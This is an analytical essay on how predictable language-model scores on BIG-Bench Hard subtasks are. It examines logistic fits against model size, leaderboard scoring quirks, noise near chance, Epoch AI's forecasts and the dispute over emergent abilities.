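An average over the whole suite has a standard error of only roughly 0.6 points, because the errors on different subtasks partly cancel. Anyone forecasting individual subtasks has to work with noisier scores. Suppose the models' scores on a subtask have a standard deviation of five points, or a variance of 25. If the standard error is 3.2 points, sampling accounts for about 10 of that 25, so even someone who knew every model's true accuracy could not reach an R² above about 0.6.

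Noise is a particular problem near the floor in Kearns's analysis. He converts each score to the logarithm of (score − c) / (1 − score), apart from a constant shift and scale, so that he can fit logistic curves with software for straight lines. On a two-option subtask, a rise from 51% to 54%, about one standard error, changes the result by 1.45, while a rise from 71% to 74% changes it by only 0.24. Small chance differences between models that are mostly guessing can therefore count about six times as much as equal differences between better models.

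The logarithm is undefined for scores at or below the floor. Some of the 4,395 models almost certainly scored below 50% on a two-option subtask by chance, but Kearns does not explain how he treated such scores.

### How the leaderboard scored BBH

The second version of the OpenLLM Leaderboard, from which Kearns took his data, arrived at its published BBH score in five steps:

1. The prompt showed the model three worked examples from the subtask and then a new question.
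2. The Evaluation Harness compared the probabilities of the possible answers and recorded the model's choice.
3. It calculated the share of correct choices for each of 24 entries, with the versions of Logical deduction and Tracking shuffled objects as separate entries.
4. The leaderboard adjusted each share for chance and replaced any negative result with zero.
5. It averaged the 24 results with equal weight.

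The first three steps follow from Hugging Face's documentation and Kearns's description. Staff explained the last two in a reply to Ilyasch2 in another forum thread, *Raw results to normalized results*. A user who followed these rules for Llama 2 7B reproduced the published BBH score of 10.35 exactly, but not the scores on several other tests, according to *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*.

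People who run the harness themselves get a "normalized accuracy", which is corrected for the length of the answer text and is easy to mistake for the chance-adjusted score. Staff confirmed in *Is the score computed by lm-eval-harness normalized?* that the leaderboard adjusts for chance only when it displays the results. The adjustment makes a large difference for weak models, since blind guessing on all 24 subtasks would average about 29% without it.

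Replacing negative scores with zero introduces a small upward bias. On a two-option subtask with 250 questions, about half of models that guess at random will get more than 50% right and keep their positive scores, while the rest get zero instead of a negative score. The average across all of them is therefore about 2.5% rather than zero. The replacement also discards information about how far below chance a model scored. In its launch post, Hugging Face describes 40% on a two-option test as an unlucky random score, but on 250 questions that is more than three standard errors below chance. A systematic fault, such as always choosing the same option when it is usually wrong, would be a likelier explanation.

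With equal weighting, Logical deduction and Tracking shuffled objects together make up a quarter of the total, because each has three entries. Kearns avoids both this imbalance and the replacement of negative results. The leaderboard published only the combined BBH score, so he calculated each subtask's accuracy from the raw results.

He couldn't recover results for anything the leaderboard hadn't tested, including three of the four tasks with open answers. The leaderboard also tested each model with only one style of prompt, so the results don't show how much better it might have done with another. Fixed prompts make comparisons between models fairer in one sense, but they can still suit some models better than others.

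The leaderboard's most important omission is written reasoning. Its BBH scores show how well models choose an answer immediately. Written reasoning took text-davinci-003 from near chance to a perfect score on Web of lies, so a model with a leaderboard score near 50% on that task might still solve it if it could work through the steps. The leaderboard stopped taking submissions in March 2025, and Kearns reports that its creators considered it obsolete because its tests did not assess models' improving abilities in reasoning and as agents.

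## Fitting performance against model size

A forecaster who knows only how large a model is can still estimate its score on a subtask, by fitting a curve to other models' scores and reading off the value at that size. Kearns uses this formula:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−α(log n − β)])

This is the logistic curve from the introduction, written as a function of model size. c is still the chance floor, α is the steepness, and β is the midpoint, which is larger for harder subtasks. n is the number of parameters, log is the natural logarithm, and exp[…] means e raised to the power in the brackets. Fitting the curve means finding the α and β that bring it closest to the measured scores.

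Take an invented subtask with two options, so that c is 0.5. Let α be 1 and β be log 14, and count n in billions. For a model with 7 billion parameters, log 7 − log 14 is −log 2, so the exp term is 2 and the score is 0.5 + 0.5/3, or 66.7%. At 14 billion the term is 1 and the score is 75%. At 70 billion, five times the midpoint, the term is 1/5 and the score is 91.7%. Other values of α give a flatter or steeper curve through the same midpoint:

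| Model size | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 70.7% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| 14 billion | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 70 billion | 84.5% | 91.7% | 98.1% |

When α is 1, a model needs 81 times as many parameters to go from 10% to 90% of the way up the curve. It needs 9 times as many when α is 2, and more than 6,500 times as many when α is 0.5. The model sizes on the leaderboard span far less than a 6,500-fold range.

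Kearns adapted the formula from item response theory, a set of methods for estimating how likely a person of a given ability is to answer a test question correctly. He replaced ability with the logarithm of model size, and the chance of getting one question right with the score on a whole subtask. The second replacement assumes that all questions in a subtask are equally hard. This is clearly false for Logical deduction, which mixes questions about three, five and seven objects. Mixed difficulty flattens the curve, because small models already get the easy questions right while only large models get the hard ones right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on one scale, treats the slope of a benchmark's curve as a measure of how much its tasks vary in difficulty. Where Kearns uses model size, it uses a capability estimated from each model's scores,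 which requires testing the model first.

The formula is restrictive in other ways. The fitted score approaches 100% no matter how faulty the questions are, and if it rises with model size at all, it rises at every size. The formula also predicts the same score for any two models of the same size, which is the restriction that matters most in Kearns's data.

### How much of the variation size explains

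Even Kearns's best fit, which has an R² of 0.52 for Ruin names, helps a forecaster only modestly. Its typical error is √(1 − 0.52), or 69%, of the error from predicting the average score for every model. For Web of lies, where R² is 0.12, the figure is 94%.

The best fit still leaves about half the variation unexplained because models of the same size get different scores. Suppose three models with 8 billion parameters score 50%, 60% and 70%, and three with 70 billion score 65%, 75% and 85%. The best-fitting curve passes through the two group averages, 60% and 75%. The squared errors then add up to 400 and the squared distances from the overall average to 737.5, so R² is 0.46. No other formula based on size alone could do better, because it would have to predict the same score for all models of the same size.

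The leaderboard has many such ties because most of its entries are modified versions of a few dozen released models. Developers train a base model further, which changes its scores but usually not its size. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counts 633 leaderboard entries built on Llama-3-8B alone. Kearns's curve gives nearly the same prediction for all of them.

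Models built on the same base can score very differently. Zhang and colleagues point to Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which scored 83% on BBH as a whole. The next best model on the same base, with about 1 billion parameters, scored 36%, not far above the roughly 29% expected from random guessing. A forecast based on model size could not have predicted the 83% score. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they note that isolated spikes like this can come from training too narrowly for a benchmark or from test questions leaking into the training data.

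R² also depends on which model sizes are in the collection. If the second group in the example had 14 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, and scored 54%, 64% and 74%, R² would drop to about 0.06, even though the scores would follow much the same trend with no more scatter. Most models on the leaderboard are small. In Zhang and colleagues' table of common base models, only about 5% of the entries are built on a model with more than 14 billion parameters. Size would probably explain more of the variation in scores if the collection were spread evenly over the whole range of sizes. Kearns's low figures therefore don't mean that making a model ten times larger has little effect on its scores.

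His test on hidden scores, in which the average squared error roughly doubled, also needs careful interpretation. The error rose on only ten of the 19 subtasks and fell on the other nine. Two subtasks, Temporal sequences (from 3.07 to 25.29) and Web of lies (from 0.56 to 7.08), account for about four fifths of the increase in the average.

The test is also harder than a real forecast in one respect, because Kearns held out the highest scores rather than the largest models. When model size explains little of the variation in scores, the top 20% of scores belong mostly to models that did unusually well for their size, and a curve fitted to the rest will tend to underestimate them. A forecast for an ordinary larger model would not have this bias.

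### Predicting the best score instead of the typical one

To avoid some of the scatter, Zhang and colleagues estimate how well the best models do at a given level of training compute. They fit a logistic curve meant to have 98% of the scores below it, penalising a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below. At 10^24 operations, the curve for BBH as a whole is at 70%. They found largely the same patterns when they repeated the analysis with model size in place of compute.

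To test whether the curve holds over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted it to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On BBH, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This result is weaker than it seems, because a curve that was much too high would have every model below it and so would also be only two points off. On average over six benchmarks, a flat line that ignored compute was off by 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the logistic curve. Their other measure is more informative because it also penalises a curve for being too high. On that measure, the logistic curve did about a fifth better than the flat line.

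This kind of curve is useful to a developer who wants to know what a model trained on a given budget could achieve with good work afterwards. It is less useful for predicting how a particular model will perform, since nearly all models fall below it, some far below.

### Epoch AI's back-tests

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) came to a more optimistic conclusion from a much smaller collection, with 36 model sizes from 11 architectures. The models' training compute spanned five orders of magnitude, which means that the largest amount was about 100,000 times the smallest. Epoch AI tested its forecasts in four steps:

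1. It used known scaling laws to estimate each model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from its size and the amount of text it was trained on.
2. It converted the loss into "scaled compute", the compute needed to reach that loss with the best balance between model size and text.
3. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of the weaker models.
4. It extended the curve to the stronger models and compared the predictions with their real scores.

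The conversion lets us compare very different models on one axis. A small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on little can have the same loss, which puts them at the same point on the axis, whereas a curve based on size would put them far apart.

Predictions of average scores on whole benchmarks (BBH and MMLU) were off by six percentage points on average across a tenfold increase in compute. The error grew gradually as the predictions extrapolated further. Individual BIG-bench tasks were harder to predict. More than half had an error of less than 10%, but a few had far larger errors, particularly among tasks scored by multiple choice. The curves still predicted performance clearly better than chance or a simple average for each task.

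These results don't contradict Kearns's. Epoch AI took training text into account as well as size, and its collection did not contain hundreds of modified versions of the same model. It also reported its errors in points, and these errors can be small even when R² is low. But a forecaster can expect errors like Epoch AI's only for models like the ones it studied, and most entries on the leaderboard are different.

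Other studies support the idea that scores are easier to predict when the models are trained in similar ways. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) covers 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and finds that scores on several popular benchmarks rise predictably with the training budget.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that related scores to loss, and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or improved suddenly. The paper counts a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, but a logistic curve might fit it well once the whole rise has been observed. So 39% probably underestimates the share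 of tasks that a logistic curve would fit.

They also found that a task can follow a clear trend in one experiment but not in another. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range, as in the example with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

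### When the small models are still guessing

Epoch AI warns that a forecast needs some existing progress to extrapolate from. Suppose a forecaster has results only for models with 1 billion parameters or fewer on a two-option subtask, and wants to know whether the midpoint of the curve is at 14 billion or 140 billion. With α at 1, the formula gives a 1-billion-parameter model a score of 53.3% in the first case and 50.4% in the second. On 250 questions, the standard error of each score is about 3.2 points, so the forecaster cannot distinguish the two curves from one test, even though their predictions for a 70-billion-parameter model are 91.7% and 66.7%.

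van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, offer a way round this. They make a benchmark easier by helping the model, for example by putting part of a worked solution in the prompt. Small models then score above zero, and their scores rise smoothly as the amount of help increases. A single curve fitted to both model scale and the amount of help can then predict how a larger model will do with no help at all.

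In one test, researchers predicted how a model trained with 10^23 operations would score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They used only models trained with at most 10^20 operations, a thousandth as many. A stronger model that had the solution influenced each word these weaker models wrote. The prediction was within 3 points of the real score of 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same weaker models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and including models trained with up to 10^22 operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

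Across several model families and three tests (GSM8K, competition mathematics and a set of expert-level questions), the method cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. This comparison probably overstates the improvement, because van Adrichem and colleagues concentrated on cases where some models scored zero, which are the worst cases for a standard curve. They did not try the method on BBH, where lucky guesses are an extra problem on many subtasks. The method also requires written solutions or a stronger model, and a stronger model can't be used to predict a capability that no model has yet.

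### Why averages are easier to predict

An average over many subtasks is easier to predict than a single one because some of the errors cancel. If a forecast is too high for Snarks and too low for Navigate, the forecast for their average may be nearly right. How much cancels depends on how similar the errors are. For N subtasks with a typical error of s and a correlation of r between the errors on any two of them, the typical error of the average is

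s × √(1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r)

Suppose that a forecaster's typical error is 15 points on each of the 23 subtasks, and that the errors on any two subtasks have a correlation of 0.2. The error of the average is then 15 × √(1/23 + (22/23) × 0.2), or about 7.3 points, which is about half the error on a single subtask. It would be only 3.1 points if the errors were unrelated, and would stay at 15 if they were perfectly correlated, because none of the error would cancel.

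Adding more subtasks would not help much. With a correlation of 0.2, the error would stay above 15 × √0.2, or 6.7 points, however many were added, because the subtasks share part of the error. For example, a model may be better all round than its size suggests.

The correlation in real data can be much higher than 0.2. After Kearns removed the effect of size from his scores, the remaining differences had an average correlation of 0.48 between subtasks. At that level, averaging 19 subtasks with a typical error of 15 points each would reduce the error only to about 10.7 points. This is a rough estimate, since he used rank correlations, but it suggests that averaging helps less for a mixed collection of models like the leaderboard's.

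An accurate forecast of the average also gives little information about any one subtask. A developer who correctly predicts an average of 70% could still be 30 points too low on Temporal sequences if smaller overestimates on other subtasks offset the error.

### The objection from PaLM

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that size is almost no help in predicting progress on individual tasks. The post compares three versions of Google's PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. It tests whether the tasks that improved most between 8 and 62 billion also improved most between 62 and 540 billion, as they should if some tasks simply respond better to size. The earlier gains accounted for only 4% of the variation in the later ones (R² = 0.04). Comparisons using two other sets of results, from the models Gopher and Chinchilla, also gave correlations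 close to zero.

Random error doesn't fully explain the result. If the middle model happens to score five points too high on one task, the gain up to that model looks five points too big, and the next gain looks five points too small. Noise alone should therefore produce a negative correlation, as a simulation in the post showed. One commenter concluded that the data must contain some real signal that cancels out the noise.

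Another explanation is that tasks follow S-shaped curves that rise at different sizes. In the invented example below, five tasks with no chance floor follow the logistic formula exactly, with α at 2 for all of them:

| Midpoint of the curve | Score at 8 billion | Score at 62 billion | Score at 540 billion | Earlier gain | Later gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 88% | 100% | 100% | 12 | 0 |
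| 20 billion | 14% | 91% | 100% | 77 | 9 |
| 60 billion | 2% | 52% | 99% | 50 | 47 |
| 200 billion | 0% | 9% | 88% | 9 | 79 |
| 2,000 billion | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0 | 7 |

The R² between the two columns of gains is about 0.01, even though every score lies on a smooth curve with no noise. A task's score can level off because the task is nearly solved, or rise quickly after a long flat stretch, so the last gain predicts the next one poorly.

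This doesn't settle the matter for the real data. If saturation near 100% were the only problem, converting the scores to log-odds, which stretches the ends of the scale, should reveal a relationship. The post reports that Gopher's results still showed none after this conversion, whereas a commenter thought PaLM's showed a positive correlation. The conversion also magnifies noise near the ends of the scale, so neither finding is strong evidence.

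Another weakness is that each comparison uses very few models. Another commenter pointed out that testing one pair of models on 62 tasks is closer to one observation than to 62, because anything unusual about either model can affect the results on all the tasks together. Epoch AI responds similarly to earlier analyses that found performance unpredictable, arguing that they covered only a few models and that performance is significantly, though imperfectly, predictable across a longer series.

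Epoch AI's back-tests support that reply, at least for averages and for most individual tasks. But the objection still applies to a forecaster who has results from only a few models. Results at 8 and 62 billion parameters give two points for each task, and the curve has two unknowns, α and β, so it fits exactly and no data are left to check it. For the last task in the table, both scores round to zero, so the forecaster couldn't tell whether the midpoint was at 2,000 billion or 20,000 billion parameters.

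### The forecast of human-level scores

In June 2023, Epoch AI also used its curves to estimate that, if trends continued, BIG-bench scores could pass 80%, which it took as human level, at around 6 × 10^25 operations of scaled compute. It gave about a 90% chance that scores would pass 80% by 5 × 10^26 operations.

Models have since passed 80% on BBH. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists scores for three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, all tested before the extra training that turns a language model into an assistant. V3.2 scored 87.6%, V4-Flash 86.9% and V4-Pro 87.5%.

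It is harder to judge whether Epoch AI was right about the compute, because these scores show that the models are past the threshold but not how much compute they needed to reach it. The compute needed also depends on the prompt. DeepSeek used three worked examples, and the standard three for BBH include written reasoning, which can add tens of points on some subtasks. Epoch AI's summary does not specify whether its models reasoned in writing. On the leaderboard, where models answered without written reasoning, Zhang and colleagues' curve for the best models is at 70% for 10^24 operations. This is consistent with 80% requiring considerably more compute, but a model that writes out its reasoning could reach 80% with less.

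Better training can also move the threshold. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a score of 86.1% for a newer model that uses substantially fewer parameters at a time than V4-Pro, and attributes the model's overall results partly to better selection of training text. A curve fitted to 2023 models holds for later ones only if a given amount of compute still yields the same performance.

Model size now makes little difference to these scores. V4-Pro is only 0.6 points ahead of the smaller V4-Flash, and on about 6,500 questions a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

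## Finding out why a subtask does not follow size

When a subtask's scores follow model size poorly, as they do for Web of lies in Kearns's data, how a forecaster should respond depends on the cause. Sometimes the models are improving steadily but the test doesn't show it. In other cases the forecaster needs to know something about the models besides their size. Four causes are plausible on BBH, and although they can act together, someone with the scores can look for signs of each.

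### Errors that accumulate

A typical Web of lies question states whether the first of five people lies and leaves the model to work out the other four in turn. Suppose the model gets each of these steps right with probability q, independently of the others. Because a second error cancels the first, the final answer is right whenever the number of errors is even. After k steps, the probability of that is

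(1 + (2q − 1)^k) / 2

The formula is easiest to understand in terms of a model's lead over guessing. A model that always gets the first person's status right has a lead of 50 points, and each step multiplies that lead by 2q − 1. If q is 0.9, each step keeps 80% of the lead, so about 41% of it, or 20.5 points, is left after four steps.

| Accuracy per step | Web of lies, four steps | Four steps when any error is fatal |
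| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 50.1% | 13.0% |
| 70% | 51.3% | 24.0% |
| 80% | 56.5% | 41.0% |
| 90% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| 95% | 82.8% | 81.5% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

The last column is closer to Multi-step arithmetic, where a second error rarely repairs the first.

When step accuracy improves steadily, the task score therefore stays nearly flat for a long stretch and then rises late. Raising step accuracy from 60% to 80% adds about 6 points to the Web of lies score, only twice the standard error on 250 questions, while raising it from 80% to 99% adds 40 points. Differences in step accuracy can also produce scatter among models of the same size. Two models with step accuracies of 60% and 70% get practically the same score, but two with 85% and 95% score 62% and 83%.

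One way to check for accumulated errors is to write questions of different lengths. A model that gets each link right 90% of the time should score 82% on questions with two links, 70.5% with four and 58% with eight. Another way is to have the model write out its steps and see whether the steps improve smoothly when the final answers do not.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports that second sign. The researchers gave 19 models multi-step questions, and scores stayed near zero up to a certain amount of training compute, then rose sharply. For each step, they fitted a line to the accuracy of all but the five best models and used it to predict the accuracy of those five. The predictions were accurate for every step except the last. In one set of questions the last step was simple division, which is hardly a new ability, so they suspect that errors accumulating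 over the steps are the cause.

Accumulated errors are a plausible but unproven cause for Web of lies. Written reasoning took text-davinci-003 from 54% to 100%, so the model could do the individual steps well and still scored near chance when it answered directly. It may instead have had too few layers. A model that answers directly has to do all the steps in one pass through its layers, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) points out that longer chains of steps may need more layers. Questions of different lengths would also help distinguish these explanations. Accumulated errors should make scores decline gradually as the chain grows, whereas a shortage of layers should make them collapse beyond a certain length. A model that counts the word "lies" would show neither pattern.

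### Scores near the floor or ceiling

If most models are guessing, their scores differ mainly by chance, which neither size nor any other property of the models can explain. To check, a forecaster can compare the spread of the scores with the sampling error, which is about 3.2 points for blind guessing on most two-option subtasks. If the small models' scores have roughly that spread, chance accounts for the differences, and a low R² among these models is no evidence about larger ones.

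Kearns's errors for Web of lies may be a sign of a floor. The error of his size-only forecast was nearly 13 times as large on the top 20% of scores as on the rest, which we would expect if most models scored close together at the bottom and a minority scored far higher. But his stretched scale exaggerates differences right at the floor, so models that were guessing should have looked scattered. They could still look alike if he adjusted scores at or below chance in a way that evened them out. A plot of the raw scores would show whether most models were at the floor.

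Scores that stay at the floor as models grow can also mislead people about what a model needs. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. According to Wei and colleagues, Google's PaLM later rose above chance without the major architectural changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed. The largest version of PaLM used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3.

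Scores can also stop following size when they reach a ceiling. Once models have mastered the skill a subtask tests, their remaining errors may come from ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key. A sign of this is that quite different models level off at the same score and miss the same questions.

### What size leaves out

Parameter counts contain no information about what a model trained on, or for how long. Training compute does reflect the amount of text, so it can give a very different picture of the same models. For these four invented models, parameters multiplied by text stands in for compute:

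| Model | Parameters (billions) | Words of text (trillions) | Parameters × text | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 1 | 8 | 50% |
| B | 8 | 16 | 128 | 70% |
| C | 32 | 0.25 | 8 | 50% |
| D | 32 | 4 | 128 | 70% |

The average score is 60% at both sizes, so parameter count explains none of the variation, even though training compute explains all of it. A low R² on parameter count therefore doesn't show that training compute would predict scores badly.

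Real models differ in this way too. DeepMind used similar amounts of compute to train Chinchilla and Gopher, but Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters. In the Korean study, Qwen2.5-14B beat EXAONE 3.5 32B with less than half the parameters. Qwen was trained on three times as much text, so its training compute works out to about 1.3 times that of EXAONE.

Training compute doesn't fully explain scores either. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance while GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA scored near it, even though PaLM was less than half the size of either and used less training compute. They suggest that PaLM benefited from better training text, with more code and more languages, and from encoding numbers digit by digit. Nobody has separated these causes, because that would mean training many large models.

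The last stage of training can also shift a model's score without changing its size. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model that scored 81.7% on BBH. They then trained it on about an eighth more text, chosen for quality, and it scored 85.3%. On C-Eval, a set of exam questions, their smaller models scored higher than larger ones with the same training loss, perhaps because the smaller models had to be trained on more text to reach that loss.

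A forecaster can look for such causes in the pattern of forecast errors. If all the entries built on one base model score above the curve, the cause is probably the base model's training. If they scatter widely around the curve, later fine-tuning is the more likely cause. On the leaderboard, models that do better than expected for their size on one subtask tend to do so on the others too, which suggests a general cause, such as the amount or quality of their training.

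Entries that share a base model also make the evidence look stronger than it is. In a 2024 study that Kearns summarises, Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 leaderboard models and kept only 591 after removing redundant ones. We can learn a lot about fine-tuning from several hundred variants of one 8-billion-parameter model, but little about size. Refitting the curve with one entry per base model would show how much the fit depends on the duplicates.

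These cases show that such differences affect scores. Kearns used only size to fit his curves, so we don't know how much of the poor fit on any one BBH subtask these differences explain.

### Questions that behave differently

A subtask's score is an average over many questions, and the questions need not respond to scale in the same way. The percentages in this invented example are how often each of five models, from smallest to largest, gets a question right in repeated attempts:

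| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question A | 50% | 55% | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| Question B | 10% | 10% | 15% | 40% | 85% |
| Question C | 85% | 20% | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Average of A and B | 30% | 33% | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Average of all three | 48% | 28% | 50% | 50% | 80% |

Questions A and B improve at different points, but their average rises smoothly. Question C oscillates, which disrupts that smooth rise. With 250 questions, such oscillations would mostly cancel unless many questions rose and fell together.

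Xu, Chen and colleagues built a forecasting method around these differences. They trained nine models with between 122 million and 70 billion parameters on the same mix of text, and used the eight smaller ones to predict the largest:

1. They had each smaller model answer every question 100 times, with some randomness, and recorded how often it was right. They repeated this with copies of the model saved shortly before and after, and averaged the results.
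2. They listed each question's pass rates in order of model size. The list for question B would be 10, 10, 15, 40, 85.
3. They grouped questions with similar lists. A question became an outlier if it was too far from the centre of any group, if its group had fewer than ten members, or if no small model ever got it right.
4. They fitted a curve of accuracy against training compute to each group, and kept the groups that improved clearly and were heading for a high enough ceiling.
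5. They extended these curves to the largest model and averaged the predictions, giving larger groups more weight.
6. They converted this prediction into one for the whole benchmark, using the relation between the two scores in the smaller models and in Qwen2-72B, an existing model of about the target's size.

Questions are grouped because average loss doesn't determine average accuracy. The loss on an answer is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so the pass rate is e^(−loss). If one question has a loss of 0.1 and another a loss of 3, the pass rates are 90% and 5%, and the average is 48%. If both have a loss of 1.55, the average loss is the same but the average pass rate is only 21%. A regular curve for average loss therefore leads to a regular curve for accuracy only if the questions are about equally hard.

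For each group, they used the formula

score = g + (1 − g) × e^(−aC^(−b) − c)

where C is training compute, g is the chance floor, a and b control the rise, and c lowers the ceiling. The last two rows of this table come from leaving out the floor or the lowered ceiling:

| Method | Error on BBH (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Grouped questions | 0.47 |
| One curve of score against compute | 0.64 |
| Prediction by way of training loss | 2.33 |
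| One curve fitted to pass rates | 3.51 |
| One curve made of several segments | 13.05 |
| Grouped questions, no chance floor | 11.65 |
| Grouped questions, ceiling fixed at 100% | 4.10 |

The last two results are good evidence that floors and ceilings matter when forecasting BBH. The evidence for grouping is weaker, because grouping beat the single curve by only 0.17 points on BBH, less than the sampling error of about half a point in the target's score. Its advantage was clearer across all eight benchmarks in the study, where its average error was 1.55 points, against 3.10 for the single curve.

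The 0.47-point error also depends on how the questions were grouped. Other groupings gave BBH errors of between 0.65 and 8.99 points, and one target model is too few to tell a better method from a lucky one. It is also unclear whether the target's results were kept out of the grouping. Xu, Chen and colleagues state that they were, but an appendix describes lists of nine pass rates, one more than the number of smaller models. When they applied the same groups to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word, the BBH error was 5.29 points, compared with 3.88 for the single curve.

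About 34% of BBH's questions were outliers, the highest share in any of the eight benchmarks. Only 53% ended up in groups that the researchers considered predictable, compared with 77% for MATH, a set of competition problems, and 94% for MMLU-Pro. Many of the unpredictable questions in MATH were hard ones that the smaller models almost never solved, whereas those in BBH occurred at every level of difficulty. The researchers report that pass rates on some BBH questions oscillate and improve little as compute grows. Random variation in the answers can't account for large swings, since the standard error of a pass rate from 100 attempts is at most five percentage points.

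The fourth cause therefore exists in BBH, at least for one family of models. It is unclear whether it explains the poor fit on Web of lies or any other subtask, because the paper does not break down the oscillating questions by subtask. One plausible source of the oscillation is a changing preference between two options. If one model tends to answer "yes" and the next larger one "no", half of the questions go from right to wrong and the other half from wrong to right, while total accuracy stays near 50%. In that case, accuracy would show opposite trends on questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no".

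Anyone with the leaderboard data can make that comparison, or fit separate curves for three, five and seven objects in Logical deduction. Applying the full method would be harder because the leaderboard recorded one answer per question, and the theory behind the method does not cover tests that compare the probabilities of the options.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Some researchers think certain abilities really do appear suddenly. Wei and colleagues call an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. Scores stay near chance up to some scale, then rise well above chance. In one of their examples, a BIG-bench arithmetic task that includes adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA until it reached 68 billion.

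Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mainly from all-or-nothing scoring. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it gets each token right with probability p, and all L tokens in the answer must be right, its score is about p^L. For five tokens, raising p from 50% to 70% to 90% raises the score from 3% to 17% to 59%. The average number of wrong tokens falls evenly over the same range, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Multiple choice has a different kind of threshold, because the mark for a question changes from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes the most probable.

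"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in performance come from the scoring rule, using the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on long answers seemed to jump as models grew, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench disappeared under the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the probability a model gives an answer and the truth. The paper also produced jumps in image models by using a strict enough scoring rule.

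They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities people had identified in BIG-bench involved multiple choice or exact match. But most of BIG-bench uses those two kinds of scoring, including about 85% of the tasks to which *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* applied its scoring rule. We would therefore expect most claims of emergence to involve them even if scoring had no effect.

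Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. They found that on six tasks the loss on the correct answer improved in small models while the scores stayed flat. But they objected that jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't need long answers, and that they could not predict from the loss when the score would rise. The second objection still matters to a forecaster, because someone who needs correct answers gets little use from a model whose loss has improved but whose answers are still wrong.

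*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by training loss instead of size. On MMLU and C-Eval, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain value. This held for accuracy, the probability given to the right answer and the Brier score, so all-or-nothing marking can't fully explain the threshold. The threshold may not carry over to other models, though, given what Xu, Chen and colleagues found about models with equal loss.

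*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also found breaks in continuous measures, several of them at the same time, and interpreted them as a real reorganisation inside the model. The measures track properties such as word length and vocabulary, so they are only indirect evidence about reasoning tasks.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models with the same data and settings can improve suddenly or steadily depending on the random seed used in training. It proposes that the probability of learning a skill rises gradually with scale, but that a given model tends either to learn the skill or not. Training many large models would cost too much, so the evidence comes from small models and from language models with some parameters reset to random values. If the same holds for full-sized models, a jump in a family with one model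 at each size may be partly due to chance.

A sudden rise can also be predictable if the forecaster has the right data. When Ye and colleagues hid BIG-bench results at random, their network had an R² of 0.94 on the tasks that Wei and colleagues list as emergent and 0.95 on the rest. One of the emergent tasks, Modified arithmetic, was among the five easiest to predict. The network's training data probably included the same jump, so this is no evidence that anyone could have predicted it in advance.

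The disagreement is partly about how to define "emergent". The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on one measure but grows steadily on a finer one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### Testing both sides on BBH

The scoring explanation works best for subtasks with long answers that must match exactly, such as Word sorting. If a model puts each of ten words in the right place with probability 80%, 90% or 99%, it gets the whole list right 11%, 35% or 90% of the time. But the leaderboard left out Word sorting, and all 19 of Kearns's subtasks are multiple choice, so answer length can't explain any of the poor fits in his data.

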